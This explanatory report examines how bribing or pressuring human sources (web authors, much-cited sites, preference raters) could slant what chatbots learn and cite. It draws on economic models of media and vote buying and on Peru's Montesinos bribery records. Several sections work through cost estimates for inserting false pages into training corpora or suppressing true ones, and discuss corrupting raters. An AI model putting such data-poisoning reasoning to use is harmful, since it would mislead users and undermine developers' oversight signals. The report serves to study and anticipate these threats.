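# How paying or pressuring human sources could corrupt the data AI systems learn from

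## How AI systems depend on human sources, and what it means to capture one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge of the world from people. They learn from text that people put on the web, and many also look up web pages while they answer. The companies that build them also adjust and assess them using the judgements of people who rate, vote on or test their answers. Anyone who wants a chatbot to praise a product or leave out a lawsuit could therefore pay or threaten the people who supply this text and these judgements, instead of tampering with the software.

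A *human source* is any person or organisation whose writing, records or judgements an AI system learns from or looks up. *Source capture* occurs when an outside party uses payment or pressure to gain control over what a seemingly independent source says or leaves out.

### Where human work enters

The *training corpus* is the body of text from which a model learns before release. Many commercial developers keep theirs private, but the open ones show how a corpus is built. The raw material is usually a copy of part of the web. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes such copies about once a month, released one of 2.2 billion pages in November 2026. Its slightly smaller June crawl drew on 33.6 million registered domains (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that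 Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents in one open corpus, Dolma 3, and 100% in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

Before a model trains on crawled web pages, one program extracts their plain text, dropping menus and other boilerplate, and others discard whole pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists the filters for one training corpus, FineWeb, which select pages by web address, language, repetition and various rules of thumb for quality, before a last step removes near-duplicates. Of crawled pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived those of another corpus, C4. The model then trains on the remaining text by learning to predict each piece from the text before it. None of the listed filters checks whether a sentence is true, and filtering can remove genuine material. FineWeb kept 0.3% of 2,000 genuine pieces of software documentation, while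 C4 kept about half. A paid-for article in ordinary prose contains little that such filters would detect.

The writers of this text are everyone who publishes, from reporters and scientists to hobbyists with blogs. Employers, advertisers or readers pay some of them, and the rest are unpaid. AI companies sometimes pay the sites that carry the text. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes licensing deals that Reddit, the discussion forum, has with OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60 to $70 million. An outsider can easily reach most of these writers, since an author with a byline has an email address and usually an employer.

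A single source could matter to what an AI system learns about a subject that perhaps four people have ever written about, such as an obscure solvent or a small-town mayor. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) noted in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that a person who threatened to withhold their data would have almost no bargaining power, because a few data points hardly affect a model's performance. That is right about a model's general ability, but not necessarily about what it learns on subjects with so few sources.

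*Retrieval*, which means looking up documents when a question arrives, narrows the set of sources much further. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the question as a search query, fetches candidate pages, and ranks them for relevance and credibility. A language model then writes an answer from the chosen passages, with citations. In the paper's data on ten platforms, citations per question ranged from 6.5 (Qwen) to 52 (Grok), with ChatGPT at 12.6. The twenty most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of each platform's citations.

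The domains that AI answers cite mostly belong to third parties. In an audit of answers about brands in twelve languages, *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) found that Wikipedia was the most cited source in eleven of them, and that 82.4% of citations pointed outside the brands' own websites. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so a source can be a tiny part of the training data and still be cited often. In Chinese-language AI search, news media, industry portals, social media and independent creators supply about 69% of citations, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026). A company that dislikes what a chatbot tells customers about it will therefore often find that other people wrote the cited pages. But some cited pages may not have a human author. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos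 (2026) ran 712 questions through four AI search engines and classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

Three facts reduce the value of capturing a much-cited site. First, anyone can already post on many of these sites. Of 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tried, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On those platforms, paying an established author buys only that author's standing. Second, the ranking of sites can change without notice. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% in roughly a week in August 2026, and that OpenAI gave no explanation. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, reported that by November a study by the marketing firm Semrush had found Reddit dominating ChatGPT's citations and YouTube leading those in Google's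 AI Overviews. Third, many answers don't involve a search. According to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, most of ChatGPT's answers to free, logged-out users were produced without one and so relied on training alone.

The last entry point is the *oversight signal*, a human judgement that a developer uses to train or assess a model. Most commonly, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Chan and colleagues explain that developers buy these ratings from specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI or hire raters themselves through crowdwork platforms. Some developers also collect votes and likes from public forums.

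The numbers of people here are small. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on one open dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Another, MultiPref, drew on a pool of 227, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). The Chinese project *Cheems* (2025) employed 29 raters, who each made about 40 comparisons a day. If they split the work evenly, each would have done more than 3% of it. Most such projects collect several judgements per item, so the other raters may outvote a single corrupt one. Other models now do part of the work too. For *RightDiff* (2026), a large model wrote detailed reasons for preferring one answer to another, and the researchers discarded any whose verdict contradicted the label already in the dataset.

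Better-paid work of this kind has become an industry. Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, Lora Kelley reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Contractors grade a model's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief, and some write the scoring guides used to train and test it. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes the work as secret, under heavy non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy makes the raters harder for outsiders to find, but the intermediary firm has all their names.

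Anyone trying to corrupt public votes doesn't have to find voters, because anybody can become one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena runs a crowdsourced leaderboard of models that every major lab uses, and that it earns its income from a paid evaluation service. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and some of its smaller leaderboards have about 100,000.

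### What counts as capture

The term "capture" comes from the economics of regulation, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it should police. Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, traces the term's move into the study of news media and stresses that a captured newspaper, unlike a banned one, keeps publishing. His definition concerns a whole media system in which most or all outlets belong to a cartel of government and business, whereas source capture can involve a single blogger.

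*Payment* is any benefit that someone gives in return for changed content, whether cash, advertising, contracts, grants, access or favours. *Pressure* is any harm that someone threatens or imposes in order to change content, such as a lawsuit, the exposure of a person's identity, the loss of a job, prosecution or violence. The two overlap. A ministry that pays friendly newspapers by advertising in them also punishes a critical one when it withdraws its advertisements. Dragomir adds that nobody has to make a threat, because editors watch what happens to their peers.

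Several familiar practices look like capture but are not. Labelled advertising, for example, lets the reader see who paid, so the source does not appear independent. The label could still be lost when the text is added to a corpus. This hardly matters for automated display advertisements, since Graf and colleagues found that their main content never appears in the text that crawlers extract. But a sponsored article is ordinary text and may well be extracted.

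A firm that rewrites its own website to become more visible in search engines or chatbots controls only itself, and Common Crawl publishes a free guide to the practice. Vendors of *generative engine optimisation* sell this visibility by writing and posting material for clients across many sites. This becomes capture when a vendor pays an existing author or site to present the client's message as its own opinion.

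Creating a fake source, such as a made-up local newspaper, involves deceit, but no real source yields to payment or pressure. Buying a real newspaper and keeping its name is harder to classify. Dragomir counts ownership takeover among the main mechanisms of media capture, and it is also source capture if the new owner's influence stays hidden.

Attacks on a dataset itself differ from capture because they bypass the author. Graf and colleagues mention earlier work on datasets distributed only as lists of links, where an attacker can buy web addresses on the list and put new content there. The attacker spends money, but the original author changes nothing. Open censorship also differs from capture, because the public can see that a court or a ministry has banned something. It is capture if the same ministry privately phones an editor and the article quietly disappears.

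AI companies' own choices about which sites to use also fall outside the definition, because the sources can still publish what they like. Klonick and DiResta call the result of these choices "invisible source skew", and it may matter more than any bribe.

### Some invented cases

A chemist with a grant from a solvent maker finds that the solvent damages kidneys in rats, and she withholds the result without being asked to. The sponsor has captured her only if her funding really depends on what she publishes. If the company drops researchers who report harm, and she knows it, the grant pays for her silence even if no one has discussed it with her. If the company would have renewed the grant anyway, she has censored herself out of a mistaken fear, which gives the company no control over her.

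Suppose an editor takes down a story after receiving a legal letter about it. If the letter points to an error, and she checks it and agrees, she has used her own judgement and the source is working as it should. If the story is accurate but she cannot afford to defend it, the sender has captured the source by pressure. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both they see only that the page is gone.

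If a data vendor pays a rater $40 an hour to compare chatbot answers, and someone else offers him $500 a week to prefer one company's answers, only the second arrangement is capture. The vendor pays for his judgement without dictating what it should be, and the developer believes that judgement is honest.

A reviewer who gets a free camera, says so at the top of her review and then harshly criticizes the camera has not been captured under this definition. If she had praised it because she wanted the next model free too, the disclosure would help her readers, but it would help a chatbot's users only if the chatbot included it in its answer.

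### Silence, slant and poisoned data

*Suppression* is capture that removes or withholds true information, as in the cases of the chemist and the threatened editor. *Insertion* is capture that adds false or slanted information, such as the bribed rater's false judgement.

A sceptic can find an inserted claim, date it and ask who wrote it, but suppressed information leaves nothing to inspect, and a retrieval system cannot fetch a page that nobody published. Suppression is harder to carry out, though, because if five people know about a defect, the payer has to keep all five quiet. A single willing author can publish a falsehood, although it then has to compete with whatever the others write. Which method is worth the money depends on prices, secrecy and the number of sources.

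*Data poisoning*, which partly overlaps with capture, means deliberately placing content in data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the placer wants. An attacker can do this without corrupting anyone, for instance by posting automated comments. A firm that bribes a journalist to fool newspaper readers has captured a source but isn't trying to influence a model, though the article may still end up in a corpus. Suppression hardly fits the term because it doesn't place any content in the data.

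In 2023, Chan and colleagues proposed a national public trust that would gather training data and license it to developers for a share of their revenue. They warned that developers might try to capture the trust by lobbying, by corrupting its board or by influencing "individual data holders by buying them off". They were concerned about developers buying access to data and did not discuss payment for altered content. They also warned that a government could coerce the trust into suppressing politically inconvenient facts in the training data, which is closer to the subject of this report. To prevent capture by companies, they suggested disclosure of the board's funding, strict rules on conflicts of interest and regular outside review.

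### The capture chain

For a payment or a threat to have a lasting effect on what an AI system tells its users, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The source accepts the offer or gives in to the threat.
2. Its content changes.
3. The changed content reaches the AI system.
4. The system's behaviour changes.
5. Nobody corrects it.

This is the *capture chain*. An attempt's chance of success is the product of the chances of its five steps, each calculated assuming the previous step succeeded. Even at 80% per step (an invented figure), the whole attempt works only about a third of the time. No study has followed one attempt through all five steps, so the evidence is separate for each step and can be strong for one but almost absent for the next.

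The first two steps are separate because a source can accept the money and still write what it would have written anyway. The third step depends on how the data reaches the developer. A corrupt rating goes straight there, but a web page has to pass the crawler and the filters. Graf and colleagues similarly break this process into parts, multiplying the chance that an outsider can place text on a page, the chance that the crawler's extracted text contains it, and the chance that it survives filtering. The product is the *inclusion probability*, the chance that a piece of text placed on the web ends up in a finished training corpus. Site owners control the first factor, so a payer who has captured the owner can count on it, but crawl operators and AI developers control the other two. The fourth step depends on how much planted text it takes to change a model, which researchers can test by experiment.

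The fifth is easy to forget. On Wikipedia every edit and reversal is public, so an editor who suspects a paid change can look up when it appeared and undo it. Klonick and DiResta contrast this with Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, which seems to have stopped updating its articles in late April 2026. By August more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting in its queue, and by one estimate other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times.

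## Economic models of buying silence and buying votes

The capture chain begins with an offer that a source accepts or refuses. Economists have modeled politicians who bribe newspapers and outsiders who bribe committees to work out how much such an offer must be worth and how its price changes with the number of sources. The models apply to the first two steps of the chain, acceptance and changed content, and one also covers how readers respond. Their results describe what would happen if people weighed money as assumed, not how often anyone makes such an offer.

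### The price of silencing every newspaper

The standard model comes from Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2005). A politician in office is either good or bad, and voters cannot tell which before the next election. If he is bad, there is some chance that all *n* news outlets obtain proof of it. Outlets can print only what they can prove, so they cannot invent a scandal, and the politician can buy only their silence.

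Let *a* be the value of the story's whole audience. If *m* outlets print the story, they split that audience equally and each earns *a*/*m*. An outlet that doesn't print the story earns nothing from it. If even one outlet prints it, every voter is informed and the politician loses *r*, the value to him of staying in office.

The politician makes each outlet a private offer before anyone prints. The *transaction cost* is what a payer loses or risks in getting a benefit to a source, including the risk of being caught. The model represents it as a multiplier, τ, so the politician has to give up τ for every 1 that reaches an outlet. The price of silence then follows in four steps.

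1. One free outlet ruins the plan, so the politician pays all *n* outlets or none.
2. An editor who receives an offer can therefore work out that the other outlets have offers too and are going to accept them.
3. If she refuses, she alone will have the story and will earn the whole of *a*. She turns down anything less.
4. Putting *a* in her hands costs the politician τ*a*, and the same goes for every other outlet, so the total is *n*τ*a*.

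He pays only if this total is below *r*, which means that capture happens only if *n* is less than *r*/(τ*a*).

Suppose that *r* is 100, *a* is 10 and τ is 2. Each outlet then costs 20. If there are four outlets, buying them all costs 80, so the politician does so and gains 20. If there are five, buying them all would cost 100, which is everything he stands to gain, so he makes no offers and the outlets stay independent.

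The result depends mostly on the third step. Having more outlets helps because each one that goes quiet makes the story worth more to those that haven't. If the politician had to compensate each outlet only for the share of the audience it gave up, four outlets would want 2.5 each, which would cost him 20 in total. Forty outlets would also cost him 20, so having more of them would give no added protection.

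Under this condition, a larger paying audience also protects the press by raising *a*, and anything that makes favours awkward to deliver does so by raising τ. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private media with many shareholders. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward, because a minister can help one of those businesses. For example, the carmaker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports. Across countries, Besley and Prat found that national leaders stayed in office about seven years longer where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market. They call this evidence crude and do not read it as cause and effect.

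Three of their extensions matter for source capture. In the first, anyone can start an outlet by paying a fixed cost. If entry is expensive enough to make capture worthwhile, bribes attract new outlets, up to the number the politician is willing to pay off. A large number of outlets is therefore poor evidence of a free press unless one knows how they are funded.

In the second extension, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. The politician needs to pay only those that find the proof, so the bribes go to the best investigators. The third extension replaces cash with access, such as an exclusive interview. Access costs the politician nothing, but an interview that every outlet has is worth little, so having more outlets again makes capture harder.

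A payer can also step in earlier and stop the investigation. Louis-Sidois and Mougin (2023), in *Silence the media or the story?*, distinguish influencing what journalists investigate from suppressing a finished story. Their theory predicts that as perceived government corruption rises, influence over investigations becomes more likely, while suppression of finished stories becomes more likely if there are many outlets and less likely if there are few. They report support for both predictions in survey data from Reporters Without Borders, using the Panama Papers leak as a sudden change in perceived corruption.

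### When more outlets make silence cheaper

In *The Price of Silence*, Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) start from the same model but change two assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion about the number of outlets. First, only some voters look for political news. The rest read one outlet for sport or gossip and learn about the politician only if that outlet prints the story. Second, doubling an outlet's readership can more than double its profit.

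With the first change, the politician no longer has to silence everybody, because he keeps office if half the voters remain uninformed. In their worked example, 40% of voters look for political news, profit is the square of readership, and office is worth 1. The following figures come from applying their formula to one to six outlets.

| Outlets | Outlets he must silence | Bribe to each | Total cost | Does he pay? |
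|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 1.12 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0.256 | 1.28 | No |
| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Yes |

The total cost of the bribes rises with each added outlet up to five, much as Besley and Prat would expect, but drops sharply at six because the incumbent can then leave one outlet unbribed. That free outlet informs the 40% of the public who look for news plus a sixth of the rest, which makes exactly half, and the incumbent wins ties in the model. An editor who refuses his bribe must share the readers who look for news with the free outlet, so refusing raises her readership only from 10% to 30% of the public, compared with 12% to 52% when there are five outlets. Her price falls by more than two thirds. With profits of this kind, the total cost approaches zero as the number of outlets grows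 without limit.

Both changes are needed to reverse the result: the audience must be one that a single free outlet cannot fully inform, and outlets must become disproportionately poor as they become small. If more than half of voters look for political news, the politician again has to silence the whole industry. If profits are merely proportional to readership, the total still dips at the sixth outlet, but then gradually rises and levels off at around 2. Trombetta and Rossignoli also find that when outlets differ in size, many small ones cost less to buy than a few large ones with the same total influence.

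Trombetta and Rossignoli offer some evidence, which they call anecdotal. Julia Cagé's study of French local newspapers found that a new competitor cut existing papers' circulation by nearly 20% and their revenue by 38 to 43%, which fits the idea that income falls faster than readership. Another study found that the arrival of a newspaper in Italian towns made sitting politicians more likely to be re-elected. Trombetta and Rossignoli count this against Besley and Prat's model, but it is weak evidence, because in a version of that model where politicians choose how much to steal, a more watchful press can make them behave better and so lose office less often.

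### Buying votes that turn out not to matter

A newspaper's silence is worth buying because one story can ruin a politician. But when a group decides by majority vote, bribing the group can cost less than bribing one person, as Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters*, a 2004 working paper published in a journal in 2007.

His example is a developer who wants to buy a green area cheaply from the neighbours who own it. Suppose that there are five of them, that each would lose $10,000 if the sale went through, and that it needs three yes votes. The developer promises each neighbour one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote proves decisive, meaning that exactly two of the other four also voted yes. Each neighbour then faces three possibilities:

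- Fewer than two of the others vote yes. The sale fails whatever she does, and a yes earns her a cent.
- Exactly two of the others vote yes. Her own yes carries the sale, which costs her $10,000, and she receives $10,000.01.
- Three or four of the others vote yes. The sale goes through whatever she does, and a yes again earns her a cent.

She does better by voting yes however the others vote, and the same is true for the other four. When all five vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer gets the land approved for five cents in bribes, while the neighbours together lose $50,000. This happens even if the sale is worth only $100 to the developer. A single owner would have held out for $10,000.

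Talking it over beforehand does not help the neighbours, since each still gains a cent by breaking any promise to vote no. Requiring a unanimous vote would protect them better, because every yes vote would then be decisive and the developer would have to pay all five in full. The published version, Dal Bó (2007), identifies the outsider's ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. The developer must therefore know how each person voted, and the neighbours must trust her to hand over $30,000 if exactly three vote yes. A stranger with no reputation would struggle to convince them.

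Dal Bó offers the result as one explanation of the "Tullock paradox", the observation that interest groups seem to get political favours worth far more than they spend on them. He cites American data in which the ratio of the favours' value to the spending averages around 10,000 to one. His model explains at best part of the paradox, since a lot of lobbying doesn't involve a vote.

Most of the paper concerns remedies, each of which affects what the developer must pay. If votes are secret, she sees only the result, so she has to make payment depend on the result. To be confident of three yes votes, she must fully compensate three neighbours, which costs $30,000. She would pay the same if votes were public but she could offer only a flat sum for each yes vote.

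Accountability is a different remedy. Suppose a yes vote costs a member $8,000 in reputation whether or not the proposal passes. The cheapest plan is now to cover that loss for all five members, for a total of $40,000. But reputation suffers only if outsiders can see the vote, so this remedy conflicts with secrecy. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the members' constituents are well informed and press them hard. This fits the use of secret ballots in general elections and open votes in parliaments.

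Members could also sign a contract that fines anyone who votes yes, if they have the money and someone to enforce it. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose. Alternatively, members could first vote in secret on whether to switch to a unanimity rule. If any one member can force the switch, the developer has to pay the full $50,000, but every member then holds a veto over everything the group does. If the switch needs everyone's agreement, the developer can block it by paying one member $10,000.

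The paper's model leaves out two weaknesses of secrecy. In *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, someone buying an election under a secret ballot pays lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay home. The secret ballot then increases vote buying and may even make the election cheaper to buy. Voters also have to believe that their ballots are secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that a politician's offer to buy votes is enough to weaken that belief.

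### What coordination does to the price

Dal Bó's developer needs an elaborate promise. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, rule out such promises and let the buyer offer only a fixed bribe for a yes vote. Capture could still be cheap, because if all members expect the others to accept a token sum, one refusal changes nothing and each may as well accept. Louis-Sidois and Musolff therefore also assume that when several voting patterns would be stable, members coordinate on the one in which the proposal is most likely to fail. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, so her bribes must be large enough that the proposal is sure to pass in every stable pattern.

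In the first example, a committee of three needs two yes votes to pass a proposal. Each member's dislike of the proposal is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and only that member knows the amount. If the buyer bribes two members, each knows that the proposal cannot pass without their vote, so each bribe must cover the strongest possible dislike, which is 1. The buyer pays 2 in total.

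If she bribes all three, a member's vote is decisive only when exactly one of the other two votes yes. Suppose members vote yes whenever their dislike is below some cut-off *v*. The chance of being decisive is then 2*v*(1 − *v*), so a member whose dislike is exactly *v* has an expected loss from voting yes of *v* times that, or 2*v*²(1 − *v*). This loss is largest when *v* is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. A bribe slightly above 8/27 therefore exceeds that member's expected loss at any cut-off, so no pattern of refusal is stable. Three such bribes cost just over 8/9, less than half the price of bribing two.

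So members who coordinate cost much more to buy than Dal Bó's neighbours, who could be bought for five cents, but the buyer still saves money by paying for votes she does not need. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that she always bribes at least about one and a half times as many members as the vote requires, or the whole committee if it is too small for that. If members' dislikes vary widely enough, she bribes everyone, however large the committee. Doubling both the size of the committee and the number of votes needed less than doubles the cost, because a member of a larger committee is less likely to be decisive.

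### Two rivals who both buy the news

The models discussed so far have one buyer. Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025), in *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion*, argue that adding a second buyer with opposite aims makes the problem worse. In their model, two rivals secretly put effort into gaining control of news items, and whoever controls an item can publish anything, true or false. Readers know roughly how likely capture is, but they cannot tell which items have been captured.

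Readers discount striking messages, because an article that would be very persuasive from an honest reporter is also the kind a captor would most like to plant. Captors spread their lies over a range of favourable messages, since any single one would become less persuasive if they used it too often. Past a certain point, a more extreme article affects a careful reader no more than a less extreme one.

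A simplified example with invented figures shows why the rivals' efforts do not cancel out. Suppose an honest reporter writes an alarming article about a chemical 20% of the time if it is dangerous and 2% of the time if it is safe. The reporter writes a very reassuring article 2% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. A reader who starts at even odds will put the chance of danger at 91% after the alarming article and 9% after the reassuring one.

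Now the manufacturer secretly gains control of a fifth of all articles and makes them all reassuring. After reading a reassuring article, the reader is about 38% sure the chemical is harmful. An alarming one still makes her 91% sure, because the manufacturer would never have planted it. Then a group that wants the chemical banned secretly takes over another fifth and makes those articles alarming. She is now only 60% sure after an alarming article and 40% sure after a reassuring one. The two sides are equally strong, so on average she isn't misled, but she has lost most of what the articles could have taught her.

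Rivals do not necessarily fight over the same outlet. Once readers distrust reassuring articles, those articles do less damage to the other side, which then has less reason to spend money there. Alonso and Padró i Miquel use this to explain how a popular outlet can stay lopsided even though both sides would like to control it. The argument requires that a captor's extra effort mainly displace honest reporting. If it mainly displaced the rival's planted articles, some messages could become more credible as capture increased. Alonso and Padró i Miquel consider that implausible, and they are probably right for a setting in which anyone can publish anything.

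The model's predicted mix of articles resembles what researchers have measured in American news. In one study, about a quarter of Fox News articles leaned right and 14% leaned left. A newsroom of honest reporters with differing opinions might produce a similar mix, so the resemblance is weak evidence of capture. A more serious limitation is that the outlets in the model are passive and never defend their reputations.

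### Which assumptions carry over to AI systems

These models all describe newspapers, readers and committees. The rest of this section applies them to AI systems by reasoning and contains no empirical findings.

Besley and Prat's assumption that one free outlet informs everyone matters most, and retrieval can nearly satisfy it. If the owners of four websites know about a product defect and three take money to keep quiet, a chatbot that searches for the product may still find the fourth site's page and report the defect. But if that site is obscure, its page may rank too low for the system to read it. The payer then needs to silence only the few sites whose pages the system would use.

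Training fits the press model less well. A language model learns by predicting text, so a statement that appears once in a corpus may leave little trace, while one that appears many times is more likely to come out in answers. In that case, a single honest page informs hardly anybody. This resembles Trombetta and Rossignoli's model, in which a payer does not need to buy every source.

The other central assumption, that nobody can invent news, clearly fails. A payer can commission false articles as well as suppress true ones, and the two need separate models. Suppression works only if everyone who knows a fact keeps quiet, so one stubborn person can make it expensive. To insert false articles, the payer can hire whoever is cheapest. Suppose four site owners know about the defect, three would keep quiet for 20 each, and the fourth wants 500. Suppression costs 560. If the payer instead wants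 false pages to outnumber the four true ones by two to one in a training corpus, eight must be included. If each page has a 40% chance of inclusion, the payer needs to place about twenty, which cost 60 in total at 3 each, regardless of the fourth owner's price.

These prices and the two-to-one ratio are invented. Whether more honest sources protect against insertion depends on how models respond to planted text, which experiments would have to determine. If the effect depends on the proportion of planted text, an attacker would need ten times as much false material against forty honest pages as against four. If a fixed number of planted pages were enough regardless of how many honest pages there were, adding honest sources would offer no protection.

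In the press model, it is also enough to secure silence on the day before the election. With AI systems, an article that a site owner deletes today may still be in older copies of the web that a developer could train on next year. Suppression therefore works best before publication, which gives a payer who wants to influence AI systems more reason to stop the investigation itself, the early kind of capture that Louis-Sidois and Mougin describe.

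A source for an AI system also usually gives up less by keeping quiet than a news outlet does. In Besley and Prat's condition, a large *a* protects the press, because an outlet that refuses the bribe wins the audience. An author whose text ends up in a training corpus usually wins no audience from it. A retrieved page may get some visitors through the citation, but many users will read only the answer. If *a* is close to zero, *r*/(τ*a*) becomes very large, and the condition implies that a briber could afford to pay almost any number of sources. This is too pessimistic because it leaves out conscience and reputation, and many people who write for nothing would be insulted by an offer.

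The model also leaves out the possibility that a source will make the offer public. Besley and Prat include the risk of prosecution in τ, which acts like a tax on each payment. For a company that wants a chatbot to ignore a defect, exposure could be worse than a tax, because the attempted bribe would become a new story about the defect. If each approach to a source carried an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be 77% for five approaches and 36% for twenty. Having many sources can therefore protect against bribery even when each one is cheap to bribe. Insertion carries less of this risk if the payer works through a marketing agency whose writers don't know who the client is.

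Dal Bó's scheme probably isn't much use for corrupting the raters who compare chatbot answers, even though several of them often judge the same item and the majority may decide. The scheme saves a briber the cost of compensating people for an outcome they dislike, but most raters have little stake in which of two answers wins. They risk losing their jobs by cheating, whatever the outcome, and the briber has to compensate every rater whose vote is needed for that risk. The scheme fits better where the members of a panel care about the result, as they might when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Even then, the briber would need to see the individual votes.

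A weaker form of the same logic may matter more. Someone who writes one web page among billions is unlikely to think that it decides what a chatbot says. An author who would never sell the deciding vote on a safety panel might well accept a small fee for a favorable paragraph about a solvent, reasonably believing that one paragraph changes nothing. If two hundred authors reason the same way, the payer has bought a change in what the chatbot says, even though each author believes their own paragraph had no effect.

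In Alonso and Padró i Miquel's model, readers protect themselves by discounting what a captor would want them to believe. Experiments would be needed to show whether language models do anything similar with unreliable sources. A language model that took every text at face value would be like the credulous readers in one extension of the paper. Two equally rich rivals might then cancel each other out in its average answer while crowding out the honest material. The chatbot's users could be sceptical, but they have less information about sources than newspaper readers do. If a trade journal supported by a chemical's manufacturer prints an alarming report about that chemical, a reader can take the report seriously because the journal had a strong reason not to print it. If a chatbot blends that report with ten others into one paragraph, the reader cannot tell that it came from the journal unless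 she opens the citations, and an answer from training alone has none.

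## What records and statistics show about paid and pressured news and research

The models of bribery rest on assumptions about how people weigh money. The fullest record of actual prices comes from Peru, where a secret-police chief bribed most of the country's television and kept the receipts. Elsewhere researchers usually have no receipts, so they compare what newspapers or scientists published with who was paying or threatening them. Both kinds of evidence bear on whether sources accept and whether their content then changes, which are the first two steps of the capture chain. The newspaper studies measured what editors printed, not what any AI system later learned from it.

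### Montesinos's prices

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. He made the people he bribed sign for the money and secretly filmed many of them taking it. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used the receipts, contracts and tapes to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

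| What Montesinos bought | Price |
|---|---|
| The private television channels | More than $3 million a month |
| A majority in Congress | Less than $300,000 a month |
| Judges | About $250,000 a month |
| A front-page headline in the tabloid *El Tío* | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| A full-page article in *El Tío* | $5,000 |
| A shorter article in *El Tío* | $500 |

The figure for judges is a guess. The known receipts came to about $100,000 a month, and McMillan and Zoido added assumed typical bribes for 26 more judges who reportedly took money. The television figure is more reliable because it is based partly on signed contracts.

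*El Tío* charged by the piece to run stories. Tabloids under Montesinos's control also ran hundreds of stories defaming journalists who investigated the government, one of whom they called "a mental midget". He mostly wanted television to keep stories off the air. His contract with Channel 2, dated November 6, 1999, gave the owners $500,000 a month. In return, they had to review every headline and news program with him before it aired, and they needed his written approval to interview a candidate or show anything that touched on politics. He could also veto any journalist. He appears in the contract only as "the Contractor", and he kept the only copy.

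No court would have enforced this, so Montesinos needed other ways to make sure he got what he paid for. He paid monthly, so an owner who broke the deal would lose the next payment. Channel 2 also had to give him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once the channel had done its part. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock, and he timed how many minutes went to each side. He could also use the tapes against anyone who thought of leaving. Because of all this checking, Peru is good evidence for the first two steps of the chain, that the owners took the money and that the news changed.

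Peru's government paid media companies with advertising and help with their debts, as well as cash. The state became the country's biggest advertiser, and its advertising spending rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999. Media companies that owed taxes could work off the debt by running advertisements for the government health agency. Montesinos persuaded a bank to refinance the $13 or $14 million that two channels owed it, and in return he fixed a tax problem for the banker. The owner of Channel 9 reportedly took $50,000 to fire two journalists.

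Montesinos paid ten times as much for television as for Congress, partly because he could replace a congressman who asked for too much. Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority, and there were 69 opposition members he could have approached. He bought twelve who changed parties and five who stayed in theirs as informants. He could not replace a popular television channel, because any channel that stayed free could show viewers what the others were hiding, as in Besley and Prat's model. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. The prices alone do not prove this, since a channel owner is much richer than a judge and a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have tempted him. McMillan and Zoido accept that wealth explains some of the difference, but they point out that the owners were deep in debt, which should have made them cheaper to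 bribe.

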